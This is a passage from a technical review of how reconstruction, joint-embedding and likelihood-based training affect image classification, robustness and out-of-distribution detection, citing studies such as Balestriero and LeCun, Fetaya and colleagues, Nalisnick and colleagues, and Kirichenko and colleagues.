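Balestriero and LeCun also argue that an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reconstruct the input, learns the features useful for classification late. When gradient descent fits a linear map from the input to itself, the error along each component shrinks at a rate proportional to that component's variance. In the two-input example, the error in the weight for the background halves nine times in the time the error in the weight for the shape takes to halve once. They found that deep autoencoders also learned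 the top components first and the bottom ones much more slowly. This would explain why the features can keep improving for classification long after the reconstructed images look good.

Finally, they claim that reconstruction is an ill-posed way to learn features for classification, because networks with the same reconstruction error can have very different features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. The two networks in a pair were identical except that one also had a linear classifier on its code and a loss for predicting the label. Both reconstructed images about equally well in training and testing, but accuracy at a given reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

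Reconstruction alone failed in this experiment, but the result is encouraging for joint objectives. Adding the label term raised accuracy a great deal and made reconstruction almost no worse, as the two-dimensional code does in the example. Balestriero and LeCun expect the two aims to be compatible whenever the code is large enough, and say that the required size grows with image resolution and background complexity. Their proofs apply only partly to deep networks. With a high-capacity encoder, the linear analysis holds at the start of training, but it holds throughout training only if the decoder is linear.

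### Why hiding pixels can help when adding noise doesn't

Engineers often corrupt the input and train the network to restore the original. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in the linear case, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel doesn't change which components the encoder keeps. With noise of variance s, keeping a component of variance v lowers the reconstruction error by v²/(v + s). This reduction is 8.1 for the background and 0.5 for the shape when s = 1, and 0.74 and 0.01 when s = 100. Noise makes both reductions smaller, but the component with more variance gives the larger reduction at every noise level.

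Hiding pixels can change which features the code keeps, because the network then has to infer missing pixels from visible ones. Suppose that six pixels all equal the label, a seventh, unrelated pixel has a variance of 9, and the code again has room for one number. With all pixels visible, keeping the unrelated pixel lowers the reconstruction error by 9 and keeping the label lowers it by 6, so the code keeps the unrelated pixel. If training hides each pixel with a probability of one half, the network can restore the unrelated pixel only when that pixel is visible, so the gain from keeping it falls to 4.5. The network can infer the label from any visible copy, and a linear code that adds up the visible copies lowers the error by about 5.1, so the best code now keeps the label.

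The best-known method of this kind, the masked autoencoder (MAE), usually hides 75% of an image in square patches and measures the error only on the hidden patches. Keeping the unrelated pixel does not reduce this error, because the other pixels carry no information about it. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raised MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. But its features are still improving after 1,600 passes through the data, and it needs fine-tuning on labels to compete with the best methods.

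Masking favors features that many parts of the image share, and these may not identify the class. In a photo of an animal on grass, for example, a network can predict hidden grass from visible grass and learn little about the animal. A mask can also hide a small animal completely, which makes reconstructing it impossible. *From Pixels to Components* (Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) describes both failures and proposes hiding principal components instead of patches. Each component covers the whole image, so hiding some of them rarely removes every trace of an object. In tests on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and three sets of medical images, this gave more accurate classification than hiding patches, and accuracy depended less on how much was hidden. The experiments used a very small network, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts at larger scale.

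The best mask also depends on the data. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, where it was initially poor. On Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, every mask made it worse except one that hid single pixels. Their method can identify, before training, a type of noise that will have no effect on any classification task. Whether other noise helps or hurts depends on the task, which the engineer may not yet know.

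### Predicting features instead of pixels

Another remedy is to stop predicting pixels. Joint-embedding methods create two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the encoder to give both versions similar features. In a simple form, with x₁ and x₂ as the two versions, the objective is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\left[f(x_1)f(x_1)^\top\right]=I$$

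The constraint stops the encoder from giving every photograph the same features. It also fixes the size of each feature, so a large variance in the pixels no longer gives a feature an advantage. A feature's advantage depends instead on how little it changes between versions of a photograph.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, calculate when this works better. In their linear model, some components of the input are important and the others contain only noise. The alterations to the photographs can add more of the same noise, with α² times its original variance. For the two-input example, their formulas imply that a reconstruction method keeps the shape only if the added noise has more than eight times the variance of the background (α² > 8). A joint-embedding method keeps the shape for any α above zero, because even slight noise makes the background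 less stable than the shape.

Reconstruction has the advantage when the irrelevant variation is weak. If the background had a variance of 0.5, reconstruction would keep the shape without added noise, while a joint-embedding method would still need some. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features vary little and nobody knows which alterations to use. They expect strong irrelevant variation, such as image backgrounds, to be more common in practice.

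The analysis also shows that a linear model trained on labels learns to ignore the noise if it has enough data, whatever the alterations, because each label appears with many different backgrounds. The two self-supervised approaches, which train without labels, can learn this only if the alterations match the irrelevant variation, even with unlimited data.

Van Assel and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes by fitting a linear classifier to the features of three deep networks. DINO and BYOL are joint-embedding methods. The last column of the table gives the relative fall in accuracy from mild to severe corruption, averaged over pixelation, Gaussian noise and zoom blur.

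| Method | What it predicts | Accuracy with mild pixelation | Accuracy with severe pixelation | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Features | 68.7% | 60.2% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | Features | 66.7% | 58.7% | 12.4% |
| MAE | Pixels | 64.9% | 46.8% | 25.1% |

This evidence suggests that retaining the information needed to reconstruct the pixels doesn't by itself make a classifier robust to corruption. But the comparison isn't entirely even. MAE relies on fine-tuning, so evaluating it with a linear classifier on fixed features puts it at a disadvantage. The usual training augmentations for DINO and BYOL also include blurring, which may have prepared them for one of the corruptions.

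Like neural collapse, invariance can also hide outliers. Choosing the alterations means deciding in advance which differences, such as colour, don't matter, but nobody can be sure which differences will matter for detecting outliers.

Pixel prediction may also have been at a disadvantage because of how researchers implemented it. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes Pixio, a version of MAE with three small changes, trained on 2 billion web images. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of DINOv3, a leading successor to DINO. If independent tests confirm this, much of the weakness in earlier pixel-trained models' features came from their training data and design.

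### Encoders for both recognition and reconstruction

Developers of systems that both interpret and generate images have a practical reason to want one encoder for both tasks, but that encoder must preserve the fine detail needed for generation as well as the features that identify objects. Their work has recently tested the conflict between these requirements in large networks, often measuring recognition by zero-shot accuracy. This is the accuracy of a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, without training on labels from the dataset being tested.

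*MUSE* (2026) reports a clear conflict between reconstruction and recognition losses when they share all their parameters. An encoder trained only to reconstruct images had a zero-shot accuracy of 12.4%. Adding a recognition loss improved accuracy but made the reconstructed images worse, increasing their statistical distance from real images (rFID) from 0.79 to 1.88. The gradients of the two losses had a cosine of −0.15, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite direction. *MUSE* calls this severe, but the angle between the gradients was about 99 degrees, which is closer to perpendicular than to opposite.

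Training an encoder for recognition can also make it harder to reconstruct the input from its features. *Twins* (2026) cites a decoder that works directly from the features of a recognition encoder and reaches a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.83 decibels. Dedicated image autoencoders reach about 31, which means roughly one seventeenth of the squared error. *Twins* reports matching these autoencoders with an encoder that also supports recognition. The lower ratio is consistent with the finding by Teterwak and colleagues that a generator can rebuild a recognisable photograph from class scores, because an image can look right while many of its pixels are wrong.

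Several projects reduce the conflict by applying the two losses to different parts of the network. *DualToken* (2025) applies the reconstruction loss to the first six layers and the recognition loss to the 26th, which rebuilds images better than applying both losses to the whole network. *The Prism Hypothesis* (2025) divides the code into a coarse base and bands of finer detail. With features from an existing recognition encoder, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 18.05 to 31.00 decibels. *UniSpace* (2026) freezes a recognition encoder and replaces only the layer that turns patches of the image into its first features. It reports accurate reconstruction with no loss of recognition ability, so the later layers can evidently pass on fine detail if they receive it in a suitable form.

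The size of the code also matters, as the two-input example would suggest. *UniWeTok* (2026) doubled the number of channels in the narrowest part of its encoder, and rFID fell from 1.58 to 1.12 while zero-shot accuracy rose by more than 7%. The extra room improved both reconstruction and classification, whereas if the two had only been competing for a fixed amount of room, one would have improved at the other's expense.

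The remaining loss of accuracy can be small. The encoder in *AToken* (2025) has a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 83.4% for SigLIP2, an encoder trained only for recognition. *OpenVision 3* (2026) reports better reconstruction than earlier shared encoders, which it says often lost reconstruction quality when aligned with recognition objectives.

The developers reported all these figures themselves. Several of the encoders also started from networks already trained for recognition, so the results show how much is lost by adding reconstruction to good features rather than by learning both from scratch. The figures cover accuracy and image quality, but not whether the extra detail helps to detect outliers.

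### When a reconstruction term raises accuracy

A reconstruction term can also improve classification by reducing overfitting. In *Supervised autoencoders*, Le, Patterson and White (2018) study networks that predict both the label and the input from the same hidden layer. They prove that linear networks of this kind are uniformly stable, meaning that changing one training example changes the model's loss on any new example by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of training examples. A stable model can't depend much on any single example, so its training accuracy is a better guide to its accuracy on new data. The proof assumes, among other things, that a small set of training examples can represent nearly any new input.

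An ordinary penalty on large weights gives a similar guarantee, but it shrinks all weights, including useful ones. Le and colleagues argue that reconstruction introduces less bias, because it selects, from encoders that predict the label almost equally well, one that also captures the structure of the input. This is plausible when the label depends on the main structure of the input, but less so for TinyImageNet, where most of the variance carries little information about the class.

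The experiment compared networks of the same design with and without the reconstruction term, both tuned by cross-validation. The test accuracies for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a standard type, were as follows.

| Dataset | Label loss only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken vowels (990 recordings) | 72.3% | 85.5% |
| Particle collisions | 65.3% | 72.0% |
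| Handwritten digits | 97.3% | 98.0% |

The largest gain, from 75% to 92% accuracy, was on the spoken vowels with a different design that first transformed the data using Gaussian functions. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the gain was about two points. The vowel dataset is tiny, and a regulariser should help most when data is scarce. Le and colleagues also divided the recordings at random, so the same speakers could appear in both training and testing. The vowel result is therefore a gain in in-distribution accuracy and doesn't show that the network would recognise new speakers better.

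In an experiment on CIFAR-10 by Le and colleagues, adding a reconstruction term made the network less accurate when its hidden layer was small. The networks with and without the term were equally accurate when the hidden layer was about half the size of the input, and above that size the network with the term was more accurate. The loss of accuracy in small networks contradicts the paper's conclusion that the term never harms performance. These results would be expected if a small hidden layer can't hold all the information needed for both reconstruction and classification, but a larger one can.

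They also varied the mixing weight in a deeper network on colour images. The most accurate version weighted the label loss at 0.01 and the reconstruction loss at 1, which corresponds to λ = 100. Smaller weights on the label loss reduced accuracy, and a network trained first to reconstruct and only then to classify reached only about 40% accuracy. This λ isn't comparable with the 1/8 in the two-input example, because the losses have different units and the network has much more capacity. Weights in flow-based joint objectives are also hard to compare with these, because the terms they multiply are likelihoods.

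### Reconstruction features as evidence of an outlier

A reconstruction term can help detect outliers as well as improve accuracy. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROSR, a classifier built for this purpose. Open-set recognition means assigning inputs from known classes to the right class and labelling all others "unknown".

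Yoshihashi and colleagues kept the network's main layers wide, because the ever smaller layers of an ordinary autoencoder would retain too little information for good classification. They attached a small side branch to each stage to compress its features into a code, of 32 numbers in the image experiments. A decoder rebuilds the image from all the codes and the class scores. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of cross-entropy and reconstruction error. The system classifies known objects using only the class scores. It detects unknown objects by joining the scores and codes into one vector, measuring the distance to the average vector for each class, and converting each distance into a probability that the input belongs to that class.

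Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. It went from 99.1% to 99.2% on handwritten digits, from 94.3% to 94.5% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, Yoshihashi and colleagues then added photographs from two other collections as unknowns. They report the F1 score, averaged over the ten known classes and "unknown". For each class, F1 combines the share of its images that the classifier finds with the share of images assigned to it that belong there, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the average over four sets of outliers.

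| Network | Training | Detector uses | In-distribution accuracy | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Labels only | Class scores | 93.4% | 0.67 |
| Plain | Labels and reconstruction | Class scores | 93.0% | 0.66 |
| Plain | Labels and reconstruction | Class scores and codes | 93.0% | 0.73 |
| DenseNet | Labels only | Class scores | 94.4% | 0.70 |
| DenseNet | Labels and reconstruction | Class scores | 94.0% | 0.73 |
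| DenseNet | Labels and reconstruction | Class scores and codes | 94.0% | 0.74 |

In the plain network, the reconstruction term helped only when the detector used the codes. In DenseNet, a more advanced design, nearly all the gain in F1 came from the change in training. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points in both networks, a small loss given the better F1 scores.

Results on other data were less consistent. The F1 score for the digit classifier rose from 0.68 to 0.79 when the outliers were letters from other alphabets, but fell from 0.89 to 0.83 when they were pure noise. In a different test, Yoshihashi and colleagues left some classes out of training and used them as outliers. The outlier detection score rose from 98.1% to 99.1% on digits and from 89.4% to 89.9% on house numbers. They acknowledge that their improvements over competing methods in this test are within the margin of error.

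The experiments also don show how much of the plain network's gain comes from learning to reconstruct and how much comes from using earlier layers. The codes come from the network's middle layers, while the detector for the label-only classifier used only its final scores. Ordinary classifiers retain a good deal of detail in their middle layers, so a fair comparison would give the label-only detector a compressed version of those layers too.

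Later work uses reconstruction more directly. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each known class its own autoencoder and judges whether an input belongs to the class by how well that autoencoder reconstructs it. Huang and colleagues train the classifier and autoencoders together and report strong results on both known and unknown classes. Because classification depends on reconstruction error, the reconstruction and label objectives both reward features that separate the classes.

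## Why likelihood training neglects the label and misjudges outliers

Likelihood training rewards a correct label so little that the model may hardly learn to predict it, and the resulting density is often higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, making the unfamiliar images appear more normal. These problems undermine an apparent advantage over autoencoders with a small code. Such an autoencoder drops part of the image, but a likelihood model has to assign a density to all of it, so it seems a better basis for a classifier that should also recognise outliers.

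### How many bits the label is worth

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) argue that likelihood training neglects the label because the label contributes far less to the likelihood than the image does. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. At about 3.5 bits per dimension, a model needs some 10,750 bits to encode it. Encoding the label, one of ten equally common classes, takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model that ignores the label and gives every class a probability of 10% loses only those 3.3 bits, or 0.03% of the total. That is 0.001 bits per dimension, too little to show up in results with two decimal places.

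(The count is approximate for their own model. They padded each image with extra channels of random noise, so their bits per dimension aren't exactly comparable with other published figures.)

A classifier that is usually right can still have a high average log loss if its mistakes are confident. Suppose it assigns 99.99% probability to one of ten classes and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Each mistake then has a loss of about 16.5 bits. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, its average loss is 3.3 bits, the same as for a model that assigns all ten classes equal probability.

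A perfect model of photographs and labels would get the label probabilities right too, because that still saves 3.3 bits. But a model with limited capacity gains more from modeling the pixels better. Encoding them 1% more efficiently saves about 107 bits, more than 30 times as many as getting the label right.

### Putting extra weight on the label

Fetaya and colleagues tested this with a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns a photograph x into an equally long list of numbers z. Training makes z follow a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in many dimensions, and the likelihood of the photograph is

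$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is high when z lies near the centre of the bell curve. The second measures how much the flow stretches the space around x, and keeps the flow from sending every photograph to the centre. Giving each class its own bell curve turns the flow into a generative classifier. The stretching term is the same for all classes, so when the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule picks the class whose curve is highest at z.

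They compared three versions. The plain one maximises the likelihood of the images given their labels. A reweighted one adds cross-entropy:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{\log p(x\mid y)}{D}-\log p(y\mid x)$$

Here D is the number of values in the image, so on CIFAR-10 the label gets about 3,072 times the weight it has in the likelihood. The last version reserves a small part of z for the label and gives that part extra weight, while the rest of z describes the image. Jacobsen and colleagues divided the outputs of their invertible network in the same way, into class scores and remaining outputs.

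| Training | Accuracy, handwritten digits | Bits per dimension | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Extra weight on the label | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Separate label subspace | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the extra weight raised accuracy by 26 points and lengthened the encoding by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image. A model loses only 3.3 bits per image by ignoring the label, so training on likelihood alone would never lead to this trade-off. The separate subspace gave slightly better results on both measures, which suggests that some of the conflict came from making all of z follow the class curves.

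PixelCNN++, which predicts the values of an image one after another, has the same problem as flows. When Fetaya and colleagues trained it with likelihood alone, it reached 3.05 bits per dimension but only 25.48% accuracy. Putting a large weight on the label raised accuracy to 85.78% but worsened the likelihood to 3.34 bits per dimension. They also tried a form of label smoothing, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes, but it brought little or no improvement, so the penalty is probably not the main cause.

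A wrong label is also hard to detect because the label contributes so little to the joint likelihood. If a classifier gives the right class a probability of 99.999%, labelling a photograph of a cat "truck" lowers the joint log-likelihood by only about 20 bits. Log-likelihoods vary much more than this from one photograph to another, so a threshold on the joint likelihood can't pick out the wrong label, even though the classifier gives the right one a much higher probability.

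### Blended images and digits on photographs

Fetaya and colleagues next tested whether their reweighted models could detect images that belong to no class. They took two correctly classified images from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel, in proportions from 0 to 100%. An equal blend of a cat and a truck looks like a double exposure, and a good model of CIFAR-10 should assign it a low likelihood.

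Detecting blended images by their low likelihood worked for handwritten digits. The likelihood fell between the two originals, and every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs. All of the blends from 1,179 pairs passed the detector, even though its threshold rejected 21.4% of the real test images.

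The two datasets differ in how hard the classes are to recognise and in how much the images vary within a class. Knowing that a digit is a 7 is enough to predict most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat is not enough to predict the cat's position, pose or surroundings. To separate the two differences, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of each digit with a grey CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit's own pixels still identify it, but the model must also account for a complicated background. Blurring the background makes it simpler.

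| Images | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on black | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model again assigned higher likelihood to the blends than to real images, even though it classified 98% of the digits correctly. So the failure on blends comes from variation unrelated to the class, and can occur even when classification is easy. The experiment provides less evidence about how likelihood training neglects the label, because all of these models were trained with extra weight on the label.

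### A generative classifier with both high accuracy and good likelihood

Fetaya and colleagues concluded that likelihood-based modelling and robust classification may be fundamentally at odds. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) showed that a model can at least combine high accuracy with high likelihood. They used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The process can also run in reverse without randomness, mapping each photograph to a point in the noise. The photograph's likelihood is computed from the amount of stretching along the way, much as in a flow. The network takes the label as an extra input, so the classifier computes a photograph's likelihood under each of the ten labels and picks the label with the highest.

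Zimmermann and colleagues trained their generative classifier only for likelihood, without an added cross-entropy term. It reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, while an ordinary discriminative network reached 95.42% accuracy. Earlier generative classifiers, including the information-bottleneck flow, had done clearly worse on accuracy, likelihood or both.

Their diffusion model and PixelCNN++ have nearly the same likelihood, 3.11 and 3.05 bits per dimension, but the diffusion model classifies 95% of images correctly and PixelCNN++ only 25%. This fits the bit count, which implies that likelihood is almost useless as a measure of accuracy. It also shows that likelihood training doesn't have to neglect the label. Whether a model learns the last 3.3 bits, which identify the label, seems to depend on its design. A deeper version of the diffusion model improved the likelihood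 to 3.08 bits without any change in accuracy. However, the evidence covers a single dataset with ten classes, and both models fell well short of the best likelihood at the time, 2.49 bits.

The new classifier also gave blended images a lower likelihood than real ones, on average over 500 pairs, so failure to do this isn't inherent in likelihood training either. Dataset shift remained a problem when Zimmermann and colleagues tested the classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

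| Classifier | Clean images | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative network | 95.42% | 74.42% | 80.21% |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 76.24% | 75.71% |
| Discriminative network with AugMix | 95.83% | 89.09% | 90.51% |

The generative classifier's small advantage comes entirely from noisy images, as expected of a network that learns by removing noise. On the other corruptions, it was 4.5 points less accurate than the discriminative network. AugMix, which trains a network on heavily altered copies of its images, helped far more than switching to a generative model. In preliminary experiments, stronger augmentation raised the generative classifier's accuracy to about 83%. The generative classifier needed so much computation that Zimmermann and colleagues tested it on only a tenth of the corrupted images.

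It also had no adversarial robustness and misclassified every image in that test. A theorem by Fetaya and colleagues shows why a nearly perfect likelihood can't rule this out. For instance, a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions could be surrounded by a shell 0.1 thick, with nearly all examples of class A in the shell and one in 10,000 in the ball. Class B lies far away, except for one example in a million that is also in the ball. An input in the ball therefore has a 99% probability of belonging to class A.

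Suppose a model is exact for class B but spreads class A evenly over the ball and shell. It is within 0.01 of the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. But in 1,000 dimensions the ball makes up less than 10⁻⁴¹ of the combined volume, so the model assigns class A almost no probability there and confidently labels everything in the ball as class B. Moving any example in the shell by at most 0.1 is enough to cause this mistake, and the likelihood doesn't fall as the example moves. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but real photographs may have a different geometry.

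### Unfamiliar images with a higher likelihood

In the elk example, the density p(x) identified the outlier that label confidence missed. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether density also identifies outliers among images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a widely used normalizing flow, on one dataset and computed the likelihood of another. The table gives bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

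| Training images | New images from the same source | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A model trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles needed about 3,300 fewer bits to encode a photograph of a house number than a new photograph of an animal or vehicle. This difference is a thousand times the information in the label. A detector that flags images with low likelihood would therefore flag the animals and vehicles instead of the house numbers.

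PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which compute or approximate the likelihood differently from Glow, ranked the same datasets in the same wrong order. Averaging five flows didn't help, nor would stopping the training early, because the likelihood gap was present throughout training. However, a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

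Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. Let p* be the distribution of the training data and q that of the unfamiliar data, and suppose both have the same average image x₀. A second-order approximation then gives

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

where Σ is the covariance of each dataset, a measure of its spread. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so its second derivative is negative. If the unfamiliar data are less spread out than the training data, the second factor is negative too, and the unfamiliar data get the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, the approximation predicts the wrong ranking whatever the values of the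 parameters. As a check, Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values closer to mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

The same effect may explain the results for blended photographs. A halfway blend of two unrelated images has half the variance of either one, so it lies closer to the average image. Blended digits also contain grey strokes that real digits don't have, and the model evidently gives these a low likelihood.

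But the variance of single pixels is probably only part of the explanation. In a model that treats each pixel as an independent draw from a bell curve, the variances that Nalisnick and colleagues measured would give house numbers an advantage of less than 400 bits, compared with the 3,300 they found. Much of the rest presumably comes from how pixels relate to their neighbours.

### What flows learn about images

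Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the layers of such flows. Each layer leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to transform the others:

$$y=(x_{\text{change}}+t)\cdot e^{s}$$

A small network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged values. The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the scales, so training favors large ones. But a large scale moves y away from the centre of the bell curve unless x_change + t is close to zero. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood only where −t predicts the pixel well. Halving the prediction error allows s to rise by log 2, which saves one bit for that value.

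The layers commonly divide the image in a checkerboard pattern, so the network predicts each pixel from its neighbors. Those predictions are easy on a plain wall around a house number, whatever images the flow was trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits, which it had not been trained on. When they made the layers predict one half of the image from the other, the flow bypassed this restriction by storing information about the top half in the bottom half at the first layer and using it to restore the top at the next.

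As a result, flows trained on CIFAR-10 had outlier detection scores of about 6% on house numbers, far below chance. Inverting the score would give 94% on this pair of datasets, but the inverted detector would then accept random noise because noise has a very low likelihood.

A more accurate likelihood doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Density added in one place has to come from another, but Kirichenko and colleagues prove that the training objective doesn't determine where it comes from. For any model and any finite set of outliers, there is another model with the same density on every training image and an arbitrarily high density on the outliers. Both models have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the design of the network and the course of training.

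Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of house numbers, and it separated the two clearly, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why flows misjudge outliers. But the same flow still gave celebrity photographs a likelihood similar to CIFAR-10's, so an engineer who used this method would need to know the outliers in advance.

Kirichenko and colleagues also limited how much information the small networks could pass on, which made copying from neighbouring pixels harder. A flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. A flow trained on celebrity photographs also improved, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than the photographs. They conclude that the properties that let flows generate sharp images can make them worse at detecting outliers.

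### Correcting the likelihood

The simplest correction is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) justifies this using a bell curve in many dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1, the density at the centre is about 2²²⁰⁰ times the density at a distance of √3072, or about 55. Yet nearly all samples lie at about that distance, because the volume there is so much larger. Similarly, the flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images that look like house numbers a high likelihood but never generates them.

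Their test takes a batch of M images and measures how far its average negative log-likelihood lies from the average H on the training data:

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|$$

The test flags the whole batch if the difference is larger than almost any that occurs with normal batches. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 42% of house-number batches when they contained two images and all of them when they contained ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of normal batches.

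It works much less well when the two sets have similar likelihoods. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it detected only about 20% of batches, even when each contained 150 images. A flow trained on celebrity photographs gave CIFAR images likelihoods so close to those of the faces that no test based on average likelihood could separate them. The method also needs batches, and Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in groups that are either all normal or all outliers. For example, a camera trap may photograph one elk among hundreds of coyotes.

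Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead try to remove the part of the likelihood that misleads the detector. They encountered the problem with a model of DNA sequences from known bacteria, which had a detection score of only 62.6% on sequences from unknown bacteria because its likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C. That share varies widely among bacteria, but it isn't what makes a species recognisable.

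Their method trains a second model on corrupted copies of the data, usually with 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values replaced at random. This destroys the specific patterns but leaves general statistics such as the share of G and C. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Suppose the first model needs 10,500 bits to encode a photograph of a coyote and the second needs 10,700, while for a house number they need 7,400 and 7,350. The raw likelihood makes the house number look more normal because it takes fewer bits. But the first model uses 200 fewer bits than the second on the coyote and 50 more on the house number, so the likelihood ratio correctly ranks the coyote as more normal.

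Ren and colleagues report a large improvement over the raw likelihood on images and the best results at the time on their DNA data. Their method assumes that both models capture the background equally well and that the background is independent of the object. The second assumption is doubtful for wildlife, since species and habitat are correlated. The corruption rate also needs tuning, and they tuned it on a different kind of outlier from those in the final test.

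Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replace the second model with an image compressor such as PNG. They found that visually simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. When they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood increased steadily. Across all their datasets, the compressed size of an image and its likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model had a correlation below −0.9, so file size alone would detect outliers about as well as the model. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as most common with "simpler" data.

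The corrected score is the number of bits per dimension that the model needs minus the number L(x) that the compressor needs:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

A high score means the model does badly on an image compared with a general-purpose compressor, which suggests an outlier. The score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor serving as a model of images in general. Serrà and colleagues report these outlier detection scores for models trained on CIFAR-10.

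| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Celebrity photographs | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

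The correction works well for house numbers and traffic signs, but hardly at all for photographs that resemble the training data in style but not in content. With PixelCNN++, the score for CIFAR-100 is close to chance, and the correction makes the score for TinyImageNet worse. Even Glow's 73.6% is probably too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared the unfamiliar images with the model's training images. In the same comparison, new CIFAR-10 photographs, which aren't outliers, score 61.8% when they should score 50%.

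Both the corrupted-data model and the compressor stand in for the unknown p(x|outlier), so their success depends on how well they match real outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues were still studying this problem in 2025.

### Modelling features instead of pixels

A flow can also model the features of a photograph instead of its pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues used a network trained to classify ImageNet to extract 1,792 features from each image, then trained flows on those features. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the detection score rose from 6% to 73% for house numbers and from 56% to nearly 100% for celebrity photographs. Flows trained on the features of celebrity photographs or house numbers detected all the other datasets almost perfectly. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the improvement isn't simply due to a smaller input.

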